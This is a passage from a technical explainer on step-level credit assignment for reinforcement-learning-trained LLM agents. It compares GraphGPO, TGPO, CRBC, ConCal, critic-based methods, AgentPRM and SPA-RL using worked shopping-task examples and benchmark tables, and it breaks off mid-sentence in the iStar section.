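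Text similarity can also merge states that require different actions. The descriptions of arriving at closed cabinet 1 and closed cabinet 2 share 47 of their 49 characters, but the mug may be in only one of the cabinets. On a shopping page, a large advertisement may change much of the text without affecting what the agent should do, while a single digit shows whether the cart is empty. No single similarity threshold works well for both kinds of change.

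Fan and Liu use approximate matching more cautiously, only to estimate how promising a state is. They compare actions only when the pages match exactly. If a state has fewer than three visits, their method uses returns from the five states with the most similar internal representations in the policy model. In a version that rewarded moves to more promising states, this raised success during training on ALFWorld from 87.5% to 92.2%. Fan and Liu caution that states with similar representations may still lead to different results.

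## Can one episode's success give credit to steps in a failed one?

Suppose an agent attempts the Coca-Cola task twice. In the first attempt, it searches, clicks "next page" by mistake, goes back to the results, sorts them by price and adds the right item. In the second, it searches, sorts at once and then adds the wrong item. The agent navigates better in the second attempt, but GiGPO gives that attempt's sort click a return of 0 because it scores each click by how its own episode ended. The first attempt provides the missing evidence that the agent could succeed from the sorted page with one more click.

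Cheng and colleagues designed GraphGPO to use this evidence. It merges a task's episodes into one graph and scores each step by where the step leads, not by which episode it comes from.

### How GraphGPO scores a step

For each page s, a program finds the distance d(s), the lowest total cost of any chain of recorded actions that leads from s to success:

$$d(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is the goal} \\ \min_{(s,a,s')} \left[ c(s,a) + d(s') \right] & \text{if a recorded route leads to the goal} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

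Here s′ is the page that action a leads to, and c(s,a) is the cost of the action. The cost could be the time or money that a tool call takes, but in the experiments every action costs 1, so the distance is a number of steps. The reward for a step is the reward for success, r, discounted by the distance that remains after the step plus the cost of the step itself:

$$R^{G}(s,a,s') = r\,\gamma^{\,d(s') + c(s,a)}$$

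A page with no recorded route to success has an infinite distance to it, which would give a reward of 0. Cheng and colleagues considered that penalty too strong because it could discourage exploration, so they set the distance to the largest finite distance in the graph plus one.

GraphGPO then compares all the recorded steps that start from the same page:

$$A^{G}(s,a,s') = \frac{R^{G}(s,a,s') - \mathrm{mean}(R^{G} \text{ from } s)}{\mathrm{std}(R^{G} \text{ from } s)}$$

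Finally, it adds the ordinary GRPO advantage of the episode, with equal weight.

In the Coca-Cola example, the sorted page is one step from the goal, the results page is two steps away, and the search page and the second page of results are each three steps away. The wrong item has no path to the goal, so its distance is set to four. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for success, the clicks get the scores below. The last column adds the episode-level advantage, which is +1 for the success and −1 for the failure if these two episodes are the whole group.

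| Click | Episode | GiGPO, step-level | GraphGPO reward | GraphGPO, step-level | GraphGPO, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next page | Success | +0.48 | 0.656 | −1.41 | −0.41 |
| Sort | Success | +0.91 | 0.81 | +0.71 | +1.71 |
| Sort | Failure | −1.39 | 0.81 | +0.71 | −0.29 |
| Right item | Success | +1 | 0.9 | +1 | +2 |
| Wrong item | Failure | −1 | 0.590 | −1 | −2 |

The sort click scores 0.81 in both episodes, and "next page" now scores below it even though it was part of the successful episode. In the failed episode, however, the episode-level term changes the sort click's +0.71 to −0.29, so the update still lowers the probability of a correct click, though by less than GiGPO would.

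The balance changes with the number of successes. Suppose six more attempts fail because the agent searched for the wrong thing and never saw this results page. Each failure then gets only −0.38, so the sort click in the failed episode gets +0.33. But the one success now gets +2.65, which raises its "next page" click to +1.23.

In the two-episode group, both attempts made the same search for Coca-Cola, so the graph contains no alternative to compare it with. The search therefore keeps its +1 in one episode and −1 in the other.

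### Results and ablations

Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 models that Feng and colleagues used for GiGPO, with groups of eight. They first made the simulators' descriptions fuller, adding the agent's location and the objects it holds to ALFWorld's text and using a version of WebShop that labels buttons and other controls. This helped every method; for example, GRPO's success rate on WebShop with the small model was 71.4%, compared with 56.8% in Feng and colleagues' runs.

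| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 77.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 71.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| 7B, WebShop | 75.0% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| 3B with images, Sokoban | 67.1% | 76.9% | 87.0% |

GiGPO accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO on ALFWorld. The graph adds another one or two points there, two to five on WebShop, and ten on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the same move from the same position always has the same result. Feng and colleagues had reported 81.0% for GiGPO on Sokoban, which would reduce the graph's gain there to six points.

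Building the graph took only about 0.1 seconds per training iteration, compared with 217 seconds for collecting the episodes. The graph also makes small groups of attempts more useful. On WebShop, GraphGPO with four attempts per task reached 74.1%, about the same as GiGPO with eight.

Removing the episode-level term lowered GraphGPO's success rate with the small model from 92.7% to 91.7% on ALFWorld and from 78.7% to 75.0% on WebShop. The term therefore helps overall despite the interference in the example, probably because many pages, like the example's search page, offer no comparison. Changing the discount made at least as much difference, though with no clear trend. Success rates ranged from 90.4% to 93.0% on ALFWorld for discounts from 0.1 to 0.8, and from 75.0% to 78.7% on WebShop for discounts from 0.2 to 0.95. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1 for ALFWorld and 0.2 for WebShop, far below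 the 0.9 in the example. The discount has no effect on a page where the recorded steps have only two different distances, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it.

GraphGPO can't help when no attempt in the group succeeds. Without a goal in the graph, no page has a finite distance to one, so the method can't rank the steps. The episode-level advantages are also 0. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose outcomes are all the same, with a limit of ten tries. With dynamic sampling, the small GraphGPO agent reached 98.4% on ALFWorld and 85.7% on WebShop. GiGPO with dynamic sampling reached 96.4% and 81.3%, which is better than GraphGPO without it. In these runs, finding at least one success mattered more than the choice between the two scoring rules, although resampling requires extra episodes.

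### TGPO: the same idea on real websites

Chen and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the Coca-Cola task, applied a similar idea to recordings from live websites. Their method, TGPO (Tree-Guided Preference Optimization), trains on episodes collected in advance, so training doesn't depend on a site's request limits. It merges the recordings of a task into a tree of pages, where a correction such as going back forms a loop.

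Exact text matching would rarely work on live pages, so Chen and colleagues use the looser rule described earlier. It compares simplified page addresses and either recent actions or a short code computed from each screenshot.

The reward for a step has four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{red}} + \alpha R_{\text{subgoal}}$$

R<sub>acc</sub> is 1 if a vision-language model confirms that the action changed the page as expected, and R<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the command is valid. R<sub>red</sub> is −1 if the agent has gone round in a loop. The last part measures progress and carries the most weight, with α between 2 and 5:

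$$R_{\text{subgoal}} = \frac{L_{\min}}{d(s_0 \to s_t) + \min d(s_t \to s_{\text{goal}})}$$

L<sub>min</sub> is the length of the shortest possible route. The denominator is the number of steps the agent has taken to reach page s<sub>t</sub> plus the fewest steps from there to the goal, according to the tree.

In the Coca-Cola example, the shortest route has three steps. If the agent sorts at once, it is on the sorted page after two steps with one to go, so R<sub>subgoal</sub> is 3/3. If it clicks "next page" first, it has three steps to go after two, so R<sub>subgoal</sub> is 3/5. With α set to 3 and both clicks valid and effective, the sorting click from the failed episode earns 5, while "next page" earns 3.8.

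The denominator also makes a click's reward depend on the steps before it. In the successful episode, the agent reaches the sorted page only after four steps, so the same sort click gets 3/5. TGPO still penalizes a click for earlier detours, though not for what happens after it.

Wherever the tree branches, TGPO pairs an action that earned more with one that earned less on the same page. It trains on these pairs with a weighted form of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one. Let k(a) be the model's current probability of taking action a on the page, divided by the probability that a fixed reference copy of the model gives it. If a<sub>w</sub> is the preferred action and a<sub>l</sub> the rejected one, the quantity to increase is

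$$\Delta = \log\frac{k(a_w)}{k(a_l)}$$

The loss for the pair is

$$L = -\frac{|r_w - r_l|}{\mathrm{std}(R_s)} \log\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

TGPO adds the fraction in front, which weights each pair by the gap between the two rewards divided by the standard deviation of the rewards on that page. The constant β sets how sensitive the loss is to Δ. Chen and colleagues intend the weight to concentrate training on the most important decisions. But if a page has only two recorded actions, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the weight is 2 however important the choice was. The weighting can therefore make a difference only on pages with three or more recorded actions.

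Chen and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 50 shopping tasks of C-WebShop.

| Training | Source of step labels | Online-Mind2Web | C-WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| Imitation | None | 31.8% | 70.3% |
| KTO | Outcome of the episode | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| KTO-Tree | Merged tree | 34.4% | 77.6% |
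| DPO | Merged tree | 34.0% | 72.1% |
| TGPO | Merged tree, pairs weighted by reward gap | 38.4% | 78.6% |

KTO and KTO-Tree offer the cleanest comparison because they use the same training method and differ only in their labels. Merging the episodes added 7.3 points on Online-Mind2Web, or about 22 tasks, and reduced redundant steps per episode from 2.90 to 2.42. TGPO's further lead over DPO is about 13 tasks. On C-WebShop, each task is worth two points, so KTO-Tree's gain over KTO is two or three tasks, and TGPO's lead over KTO-Tree is half a task.

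The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. It also does not say whether the test tasks were kept separate from the recorded tasks, so part of the improvement over the untrained model may come from practice on the test tasks. That would help all the trained models, so comparing them with each other would still be informative.

### When the shortest route was luck

Both methods measure progress by the shortest recorded route, and a single episode can create one. Suppose four attempts go from the results page to a page of special offers, where one picks the right item with its next click and the other three fail. Four other attempts sort the results and all succeed, but need two more clicks after sorting. With a discount of 0.9, GraphGPO gives the click on "special offers" a higher value (0.81) than the sort click (0.729), even though sorting led to success more often.

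Whether this is a mistake depends on why the other three attempts failed. If the right item is always on the offers page and the agent clicked something else, it can learn the right click, and the offers page is the shorter route. Ignoring frequencies can then help. The agent in the earlier example, which kept adding a sponsored product after sorting, did worse on average when it sorted, so training on an accurate advantage would lead it to stop sorting. GraphGPO would keep rewarding the sort click, as long as one attempt had succeeded from the sorted page and no other recorded route was as short.

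If the offer was available for only a minute, though, the agent cannot repeat the success, and the short route is misleading. Cheng and colleagues prove that, of two actions, the one that brings the agent closer to the goal always gets the higher graph-based advantage. But the proof measures distance in the recorded graph and assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action on the same page always leads to the same next page. A second proof, which shows that GraphGPO's scores vary less than GiGPO's, treats that graph as fixed, although another eight attempts would produce a different graph with different distances.

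Even in a deterministic simulator, the shortest route can depend on information the agent didn't have. If one attempt in ALFWorld opens drawer 3 first and finds the mug, going straight to drawer 3 scores higher in the graph than searching drawer 1, even though the agent had no reason to prefer either before looking. Over many tasks, such scores should average out to a preference for places where mugs are common, so this is mostly noise, but GraphGPO adds it to every task that involves searching.

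Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise the objection about rare routes in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, and retrained GraphGPO alongside GiGPO. In Sokoban, GraphGPO's lead shrank to one point (77.6% against 76.6%). On ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, GraphGPO scored 77.3% against GiGPO's 79.7% with four attempts per task, and 87.5% against 93.0% with sixteen. The wider gap at sixteen would fit the objection, because larger groups contain more chance discoveries, but these last figures have no measure of spread, and the gap at sixteen is only seven of 128 test episodes.

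### Averaging over the routes

Several later methods keep the merged graph but replace the shortest route with an average. They differ in what they average and how far they propagate evidence through the graph.

G2PO, from Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, gives each page the average discounted return of all visits to it. It judges a step in two ways, by comparing the value of the next page with those that other steps from the same page led to, and by the gain in value from one page to the next:

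$$\delta = V(s') - V(s)$$

G2PO standardises this gain across all steps in the graph, so a large advance counts for more than a slightly better choice on an unimportant page. Wang and colleagues compared the resulting scores with how often the agent succeeded after each action. The correlation was weak but clearly higher for this global comparison (0.25) than for the local one (0.05) or the ordinary GRPO advantage (0.03).

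Ren and colleagues' method, Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure (CRBC), makes the values consistent with one another. The value of each page must equal the discounted average value of the pages that follow it, weighted by how often the attempts went there:

$$V(s) = \beta \sum_{a} \mu(a \mid s) \sum_{x} P(x \mid s,a)\,V(x)$$

Here μ is the share of visits to page s in which the agent took action a, P is the share of those actions that led to page x, and β is a discount. Success has a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. A program solves these equations for all pages at once, so an episode can affect the value of a page it never visited. The credit for an action is the discounted value of where it leads minus the value of the page it starts from.

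*Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, ConCal (Continuation Calibration). ConCal shares what happened later only between visits reached from the same previous page by the same action. Each visit's result moves towards the average of its matches, keeping 1/(n + 1) of its difference from that average if the matches come from n episodes. ConCal repeats this calculation backwards through the episodes, so earlier steps benefit too.

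The two Coca-Cola attempts show how much the choice matters. Each row of the table gives the values a method uses to compare the three clicks on the results page, with a discount of 0.9 throughout. The scales differ slightly between rows, so values should only be compared within a row.

| Method | Sort, successful episode | Sort, failed episode | Next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 0.90 | 0 | 0.73 |
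| GraphGPO | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| G2PO | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| CRBC | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| ConCal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

G2PO treats the two sort clicks alike but ranks "next page" above both, because the only attempt that reached the second page of results succeeded, while the sorted page has one success and one failure. CRBC avoids this error because the second page leads only back to the first in the recorded episodes, so the second page's value cannot exceed the first's. ConCal narrows the gap between the two sort clicks but does not close it. More episodes would help all three methods, especially G2PO.

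The next table compares each method's results with the 1.5B model to a GiGPO baseline from the same paper. Only the two figures within a cell are comparable, because GRPO's success rate on WebShop ranges from 57% to 71% across these papers.

| Method | ALFWorld, GiGPO → method | WebShop, GiGPO → method |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 90.9% → 92.7% | 73.8% → 78.7% |
| G2PO | 86.7% → 95.0% | 67.4% → 71.2% |
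| CRBC | 89.3% → 96.1% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ConCal | 90.9% → 94.3% | 73.4% → 79.7% |

In CRBC's ablation, the agent reached 93.0% on ALFWorld when Ren and colleagues only averaged the returns of identical actions on the same page, without passing evidence between pages. Full propagation added about three points. CRBC weights the step-level advantage five times as heavily as the episode-level one, and with equal weights it reached only 93.8%. The heavier step-level weight should also keep good steps in failed episodes from ending up with negative credit, which happened in the first example because the episode's −1 outweighed the step's +0.71.

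*GAGPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate episode-level advantage. It averages returns by page, as G2PO does, then adds to each step's gain in value a discounted share of later gains in the same episode. The small model reached 93.5% on ALFWorld and 78.1% on WebShop, compared with 88.1% and 62.5% for GiGPO in the paper's own runs. The later gains carry some information about the outcome back to every step, which may be why GAGPO works without the episode-level term that GraphGPO needed.

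In one WebShop task from the ConCal experiments, the agent had to find a product in the colour "Zest" and size 5X. After choosing the colour, the agent selected 5X in one attempt, which later failed, and needlessly selected Zest again in another, which later succeeded. GiGPO gave more credit to the repeated click. ConCal used what had happened after matching visits in other attempts and gave more credit to selecting the size.

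Many steps do not get such a correction. Chen and colleagues compared the scores with returns from held-out episodes. On WebShop, ConCal ordered pairs of actions correctly 81.8% of the time, up from 74.5% with single returns. On ALFWorld the figure rose only from 58.8% to 61.2%, so the agent improved even though many comparisons were still wrong or too close to decide.

### Routes that do not exist

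All these methods assume that two visits recorded as the same page are interchangeable. If they are not, the graph can join the beginning of one episode to the end of another and produce a route that no agent could follow.

In the earlier shop example, the sorted list looks the same with or without the cola in the cart. In one successful attempt, the agent adds the cola, returns to the list and stops. Merging the two visits to the list makes it appear one step from success, because stopping there worked once. It also creates the route "search, sort, stop", which leaves the cart empty. The step that adds the cola leads from the list back to the list, so it looks wasted, and every earlier page appears one step closer to the goal than it is. Averaging does not remove the error, because CRBC would also combine visits with and without the cola, producing a value that is right for neither.

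The extra text that Cheng and colleagues added to ALFWorld guards against this by placing an agent at the countertop with a dirty cloth and one with a clean cloth at different points in the graph. ConCal's matching rule also separates the two visits to the list, since one follows the sort click and the other follows "add to cart". But the rule uses only the previous step, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that visits it matches may still differ in their full history or hidden state.

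Stricter matching causes the opposite error, because it fails to merge visits that should be merged. When Cheng and colleagues inserted up to two random advertisements into each WebShop page, GraphGPO's success rate under exact matching fell from 78.7% to 74.2%. When they instead merged pages whose embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) were more than 95% similar, the rate was 78.3%. Wang and colleagues found a similar result for G2PO on ALFWorld. With irrelevant sentences added and approximate matching, its success rate was 95.3%, compared with 95.0% on the clean text. The added text in both tests was irrelevant by design, and neither test included the harder case in which the only visible difference between two states is a single digit beside the cart icon.

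Some environments offer little to merge. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code, Wang and colleagues found an average of two visits per state, compared with about five in WebShop and ALFWorld. G2PO beat GRPO by 2.8 points in AppWorld (27.6% to 24.8%), a much smaller lead than on the other two benchmarks.

The step limit can also make a merged route impossible. A WebShop episode in these experiments ends after 15 steps, but GraphGPO merges two visits to the same results page even if one happens at step 3 and the other at step 14. A route that needs three more clicks can't be finished from step 14, yet GraphGPO gives its first click the same reward there as at step 3.

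## Can a model learn the worth of each step from final scores alone?

Comparing attempts works only when they reach pages that a program can match. A critic is a second model that reads a page and predicts the agent's chance of success from there. It can rate even a page that no other attempt has visited, because it has learned from similar pages in other episodes and tasks. In WebRL, Qi and colleagues give the critic the page's HTML and the list of earlier actions, so it can in principle distinguish a product list with the cola already in the cart from the same list before the cola was added.

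The critic learns from final scores alone. Every page in an episode receives the episode's outcome R (1 or 0) as its label, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the labels and the predictions V(s):

$$L(V) = -\left[R \log V(s) + (1-R)\log\bigl(1-V(s)\bigr)\right]$$

The conflicting labels that cause trouble when a developer labels each click with its episode's outcome are useful for training a critic. If pages like the sorted product list led to success in four episodes out of ten, the loss is lowest when the critic predicts the success rate, 0.4.

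### How a change in the prediction becomes credit

If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after a click, the click gets a credit of 0.2. The formal name for this quantity is the one-step temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward r<sub>t</sub> is 0 until the last step. No page follows the last step, so the error there is the outcome minus the final prediction.

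Suppose a user wants the cheapest pack of 12 cans of Coca-Cola. The agent searches, sorts by price, opens the right product, selects 6 cans instead of 12, and adds the pack to the cart. The predictions below are invented, and future rewards are not discounted.

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | TD error | GAE, λ = 0.5 | GAE, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.30 |
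| Sort by price | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.06 | −0.42 |
| Open the right product | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |
| Select 6 cans | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| Add to cart | 0.10 | 0 (outcome) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

In the TD column, the wrong pack size gets most of the negative credit, and the three correct steps get positive credit. If the agent succeeds at this task 40% of the time, GRPO without the division would give −0.40 to all five steps. The five TD errors also add up to −0.40, but each one reflects how much the critic's estimate of the chance of success changed at that step.

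This works only as well as the critic predicts. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) lets a developer choose how far to trust it, by adding later TD errors with a weight that shrinks at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

With λ at 0, only the step's own TD error counts. With λ at 1 and no discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the prediction for the current page. This estimate is right on average even if the critic is wrong, but it has almost all the noise of the outcome. Lower values of λ reduce the noise but allow the critic's errors to bias the estimate.

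The last column of the table shows that GAE alone does not keep correct early steps from being penalized. At λ = 0.95, the correct search, sort and product clicks all get negative credit because GAE passes most of the −0.70 back to them. Episodes in which the agent chooses the right pack would offset this, as they do under GRPO.

### Why critics are hard to train on web tasks

A critic can reach a low loss without learning anything about individual steps. If an agent succeeds in 4% of episodes, predicting 0.04 for every page is nearly always close to the label. In the five-step example, a critic that predicts 0.4 everywhere produces a TD error of −0.40 at the last click and 0 at every earlier step. With λ at 0, only the last click gets a negative advantage. With λ at 0.95, all five steps get advantages between −0.33 and −0.40, which is almost what GRPO would give them without training a second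 model.

Successes are also concentrated in a few tasks. In the first iteration of Fan and colleagues' training on WebShop, all the successful episodes came from two of the 16 tasks. A critic trained on that batch could just as easily learn to recognize those two tasks as to recognize a promising page.

The page text makes this harder. Selecting 6 cans instead of 12 may change only a few characters in a page of several thousand, but the critic has to lower its prediction sharply in response. On a results page with hundreds of links and prices, nearly all the differences between two visits are irrelevant.

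The correct prediction also keeps changing. A critic estimates how often the current policy succeeds, so its estimate for the sorted page becomes too low once the agent learns to avoid the sponsored product. The critic therefore has to keep updating its estimates while the policy is learning from them.

Finally, a second large network takes a lot of compute. WebRL's critic starts as a copy of the imitation-trained agent, with a new output layer that produces a number. Feng and colleagues also list extra settings to tune and longer training as drawbacks of PPO, which combines its critic with GAE.

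They compared PPO with GRPO on the same Qwen2.5 models, and the order depended on the size of the model:

| Model and benchmark | PPO, with critic | GRPO, without critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% |
| 7B, WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% |

The WebShop results varied by about 3 to 5 points between seeds, so neither method has a clear lead there. On ALFWorld, PPO's deficit with the small model is too large to attribute to seed variation. The small model's critic may have had too few successes to learn from, since the untrained 1.5B model solved only 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 14.8% for the 7B model. The larger critic may also have been better at reading the pages.

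### DigiRL and WebRL

Two systems from 2024 adapted critics to this kind of task. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones from screenshots, on tasks that included web shopping. They wanted to avoid the methods then common for language models, which needed several value networks with delayed copies, could converge slowly, and were sensitive to their settings.

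DigiRL trains two simpler value functions with the cross-entropy loss above. One predicts success from the instruction and helps choose tasks for practice. The other predicts it from the current state, here the last two screenshots, and supplies the credit for a step:

$$A_h = \lambda^{H-h}R + \left(1-\lambda^{H-h}R\right)\delta_h$$

H is the last step of the episode, and the TD error is undiscounted. If the episode succeeds, late steps get most of their credit from the outcome, while early steps get more of theirs from the critic. If it fails, R is 0 and the credit is just the TD error. The first three steps of the failed cola episode would therefore keep their TD errors of +0.10, +0.20 and +0.10 as credit.

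The policy then imitates only the actions whose advantage passes a filter, so it can learn from good steps in failed episodes if the critic rates them highly enough. DigiRL's success rate rose from 17.7% after imitating human demonstrations to 67.2%. An agent that imitated its own successful episodes reached 57.8%. The difference is partly due to how DigiRL chooses tasks, so it does not measure the effect of the critic alone.

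DigiRL's agent also needed continued training to stay up to date. When Bai and colleagues stopped training one version in early June 2024 and tested it from 7 to 11 June, its performance declined as websites and apps changed. A critic trained on old pages can go out of date in the same way.

WebRL, released later that year, uses a similar critic but gives every step an equal mixture of the TD error and the final outcome:

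$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(R - V(s_t)\bigr)$$

In a failed episode, a step's credit is half the next prediction minus the current one, so it is positive only if the step more than doubles the predicted chance of success. In the cola episode, searching and sorting would each get −0.15 and opening the right product would get −0.30. The formula reduces the negative credit that correct steps get for a late error but doesn't eliminate it.

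The WebRL results do not show how much the critic helped. Agents trained by reinforcement learning got stuck in loops less often than agents trained by imitation, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the critic's estimates of long-term value. But they did not test WebRL without the critic, and WebAgent-R1 later reached a slightly higher score without one. The critic was evidently not enough by itself. When Qi and colleagues kept it but used an ordinary policy-gradient update, with no replay of old successes and no penalty for moving away from the previous policy, the agent soon did worse than it had at the start of training.

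### AgentPRM

A process reward model can also learn to score steps from outcomes. In mathematics, such a model can judge whether a line of working is correct. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that a web step has no such clear-cut correctness. If the agent clicks the wrong button, it can return with the back button and lose only two steps. An agent that has to log in before posting a comment must leave the page where the comment belongs, which may look like a step in the wrong direction.

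AgentPRM therefore scores steps by what they do to the chance of success. A step's "promise" is Q(s,a), the probability that the agent succeeds after taking action a on page s. Its "progress" is the change from the promise of the previous step:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

When each action has a fixed result and rewards come only at the end, the previous step's promise equals the value of the current page. Progress then equals the advantage, which is also the change in prediction that a critic provides. With a perfect estimate of promise, the login page would already count as useful, because the agent cannot post without it.

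Training on progress helps because learned estimates are imperfect. Suppose the correct promises for two consecutive steps are 0.5 and 0.7. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.6 are each wrong by 0.1, and so are predictions of 0.6 and 0.8. An ordinary loss scores the two pairs equally, although only the second captures the improvement of 0.2. AgentPRM adds a penalty for errors in the difference, which gives the second pair a lower loss. When Xi and colleagues removed this penalty, performance fell on all their agent tasks.

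The usual way to obtain step labels is Monte Carlo sampling, in which the agent continues many times from each step. For each task, Xi and colleagues compared one episode with 16 continuations from every step against 16 ordinary episodes without extra continuations. For the ordinary episodes, they used temporal differences and GAE to set a target for each prediction:

$$\hat{Q}_t = \hat{Q}_{t-1} + \hat{A}_t$$

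The first term on the right is the model's current prediction for the previous step, and the second is the GAE estimate. The last step's target is the outcome. The model recalculates the targets for earlier steps as it improves, so a prediction learned from one episode can influence the target in another. The influence is modest on WebShop. With λ at 0.95 and at most six steps, the outcome makes up at least 77% of each target if there is no discounting.

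Xi and colleagues tested these scores mainly by using them to guide search rather than to train the agent. In beam search, the agent proposes several actions from each partial episode, the reward model scores them, and the search continues only from the best. The table gives success rates on 100 WebShop tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, when the search keeps either four or eight partial episodes and tries the same number of actions from each.

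| Reward model | Four kept | Eight kept |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the outcome only | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Copies the episode's outcome to every step | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Monte Carlo labels | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| AgentPRM | 72.5% | 76.0% |

After training on its own successful episodes, the same agent solved 48.0% of tasks without search. Widening the search lowered performance with the first two reward models, probably because it turned up more bad actions that a flawed model overrates, but performance with AgentPRM kept improving.

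The Monte Carlo labels took 1.9 times as many tokens to produce on WebShop, and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms and objects. But Xi and colleagues used a crude version of the method, which labels a step 1 if any of the 16 continuations succeeds. A step with a 10% chance of success would get that label 81% of the time. Labeling each step with the fraction of continuations that succeed would distinguish it from a step with a 90% chance.

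The AgentPRM paper also reports that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the first two reward models, averaged over three tasks. In those tests, the agent completes many episodes and the reward model picks the best, so the figure measures the compute needed to use the scores, not to learn them. This method works in a simulator, where the agent can make many purchases and discard all but one, but not in a real shop.

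Xi and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with AgentPRM, using PPO, only in BabyAI and TextCraft, a game about crafting items. Training was more stable than with the other reward models. The WebShop results show that AgentPRM's scores can be used to rank actions, but not how well they would work for training a web agent.

### SPA-RL

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, divide the final reward among the steps. Their agent first learns from demonstrations and then makes ten attempts at each training task. A second model, the progress estimator, reads the history up to each step and gives the step a contribution ĉ<sub>t</sub>. Training makes the contributions add up to the final reward R:

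$$L = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{c}_t - R\right)^2$$

PPO then uses the contributions as intermediate rewards.

The sum alone does not determine how to divide the reward. For a successful episode of five steps, contributions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 1. So do five contributions of 0.2, or four of 0 followed by a 1. In general, one can choose any numbers φ<sub>0</sub> to φ<sub>T</sub>, with the first and last equal to 0, and replace the contributions by

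$$c'_t = c_t + \varphi_t - \varphi_{t-1}$$

The additions sum to zero over the episode, so they don't change the loss. Because the estimator sees the whole history at the last step, it could assign the entire reward to that step and still fit the data perfectly, which would reproduce the original problem of a reward that arrives only at the end.

In practice, a single network scores the steps of many episodes and tends to give similar steps similar scores. If sorting by price is more common in successful episodes, giving that step a positive score helps the network fit the data. This tendency favours some ways of dividing the final score among steps, but it does not guarantee that the resulting division reflects what caused the success.

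Wang and colleagues tested two alternatives to the learned contributions on ALFWorld: dividing the final score equally among the steps and assigning random step rewards. Neither did better than ordinary PPO, but the learned contributions did, so the estimator had learned something useful beyond making the contributions add up to the final score.

How much it added is less clear, because the full method also gives a reward of 0.5 for every action the environment can execute. The table shows results on 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with Llama-3.2-3B.

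| Training | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 73.1% | 98 |
| PPO with the outcome only | 73.9% | 99 |
| PPO with learned contributions | 77.6% | 104 |
| PPO with executable-action reward | 77.6% | 104 |
| PPO with both | 79.1% | 106 |

Adding either the learned estimator or the simple check on executable actions to PPO solved five more tasks than PPO alone, and adding both solved seven more. The check also has a high weight, since ten executable actions earn 5 while the contributions of a successful episode add up to about 1. Without discounting, this would favour longer episodes. On WebShop, where the environment lists the available actions and the agents always chose valid ones, the check scores every step the same. SPA-RL reached 64.1% there, 1.1 points above the next-best method, a difference of about two of the 200 test tasks.

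Wang and colleagues argue that PPO needs this help because TD errors vanish at all but the last steps when the reward is delayed. Their derivation assumes that the expected reward is the same in every state. Under that assumption, selecting 6 cans instead of 12 would not change the chance of success. A good critic would instead produce a large TD error at that step. The argument better describes a critic that has failed to tell pages apart, which is a real risk when successes are rare.

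### iStar

The method iStar learns step rewards from preferences between whole episodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a separate copy of the agent's model to favour successful episodes over failed ones. The copy serves as the process reward model. A step's reward depends on how much more likely the action is under the copy, π<sub>φ</sub>, than under the policy that took it, π<sub>old</sub>:

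$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the task and everything the agent has seen and done so far. If the policy chose the sort button with probability 0.4 and the copy gives it 0.6, the reward is positive. If the policy chose the wrong pack size with probability 0.3 and the copy gives that choice 0.1, the reward is negative.

The copy learns through a form of DPO, the method that TGPO uses for pairs of clicks. Here the pair consists of a successful episode τ<sup>+</sup> and a failed one τ<sup>−</sup>:

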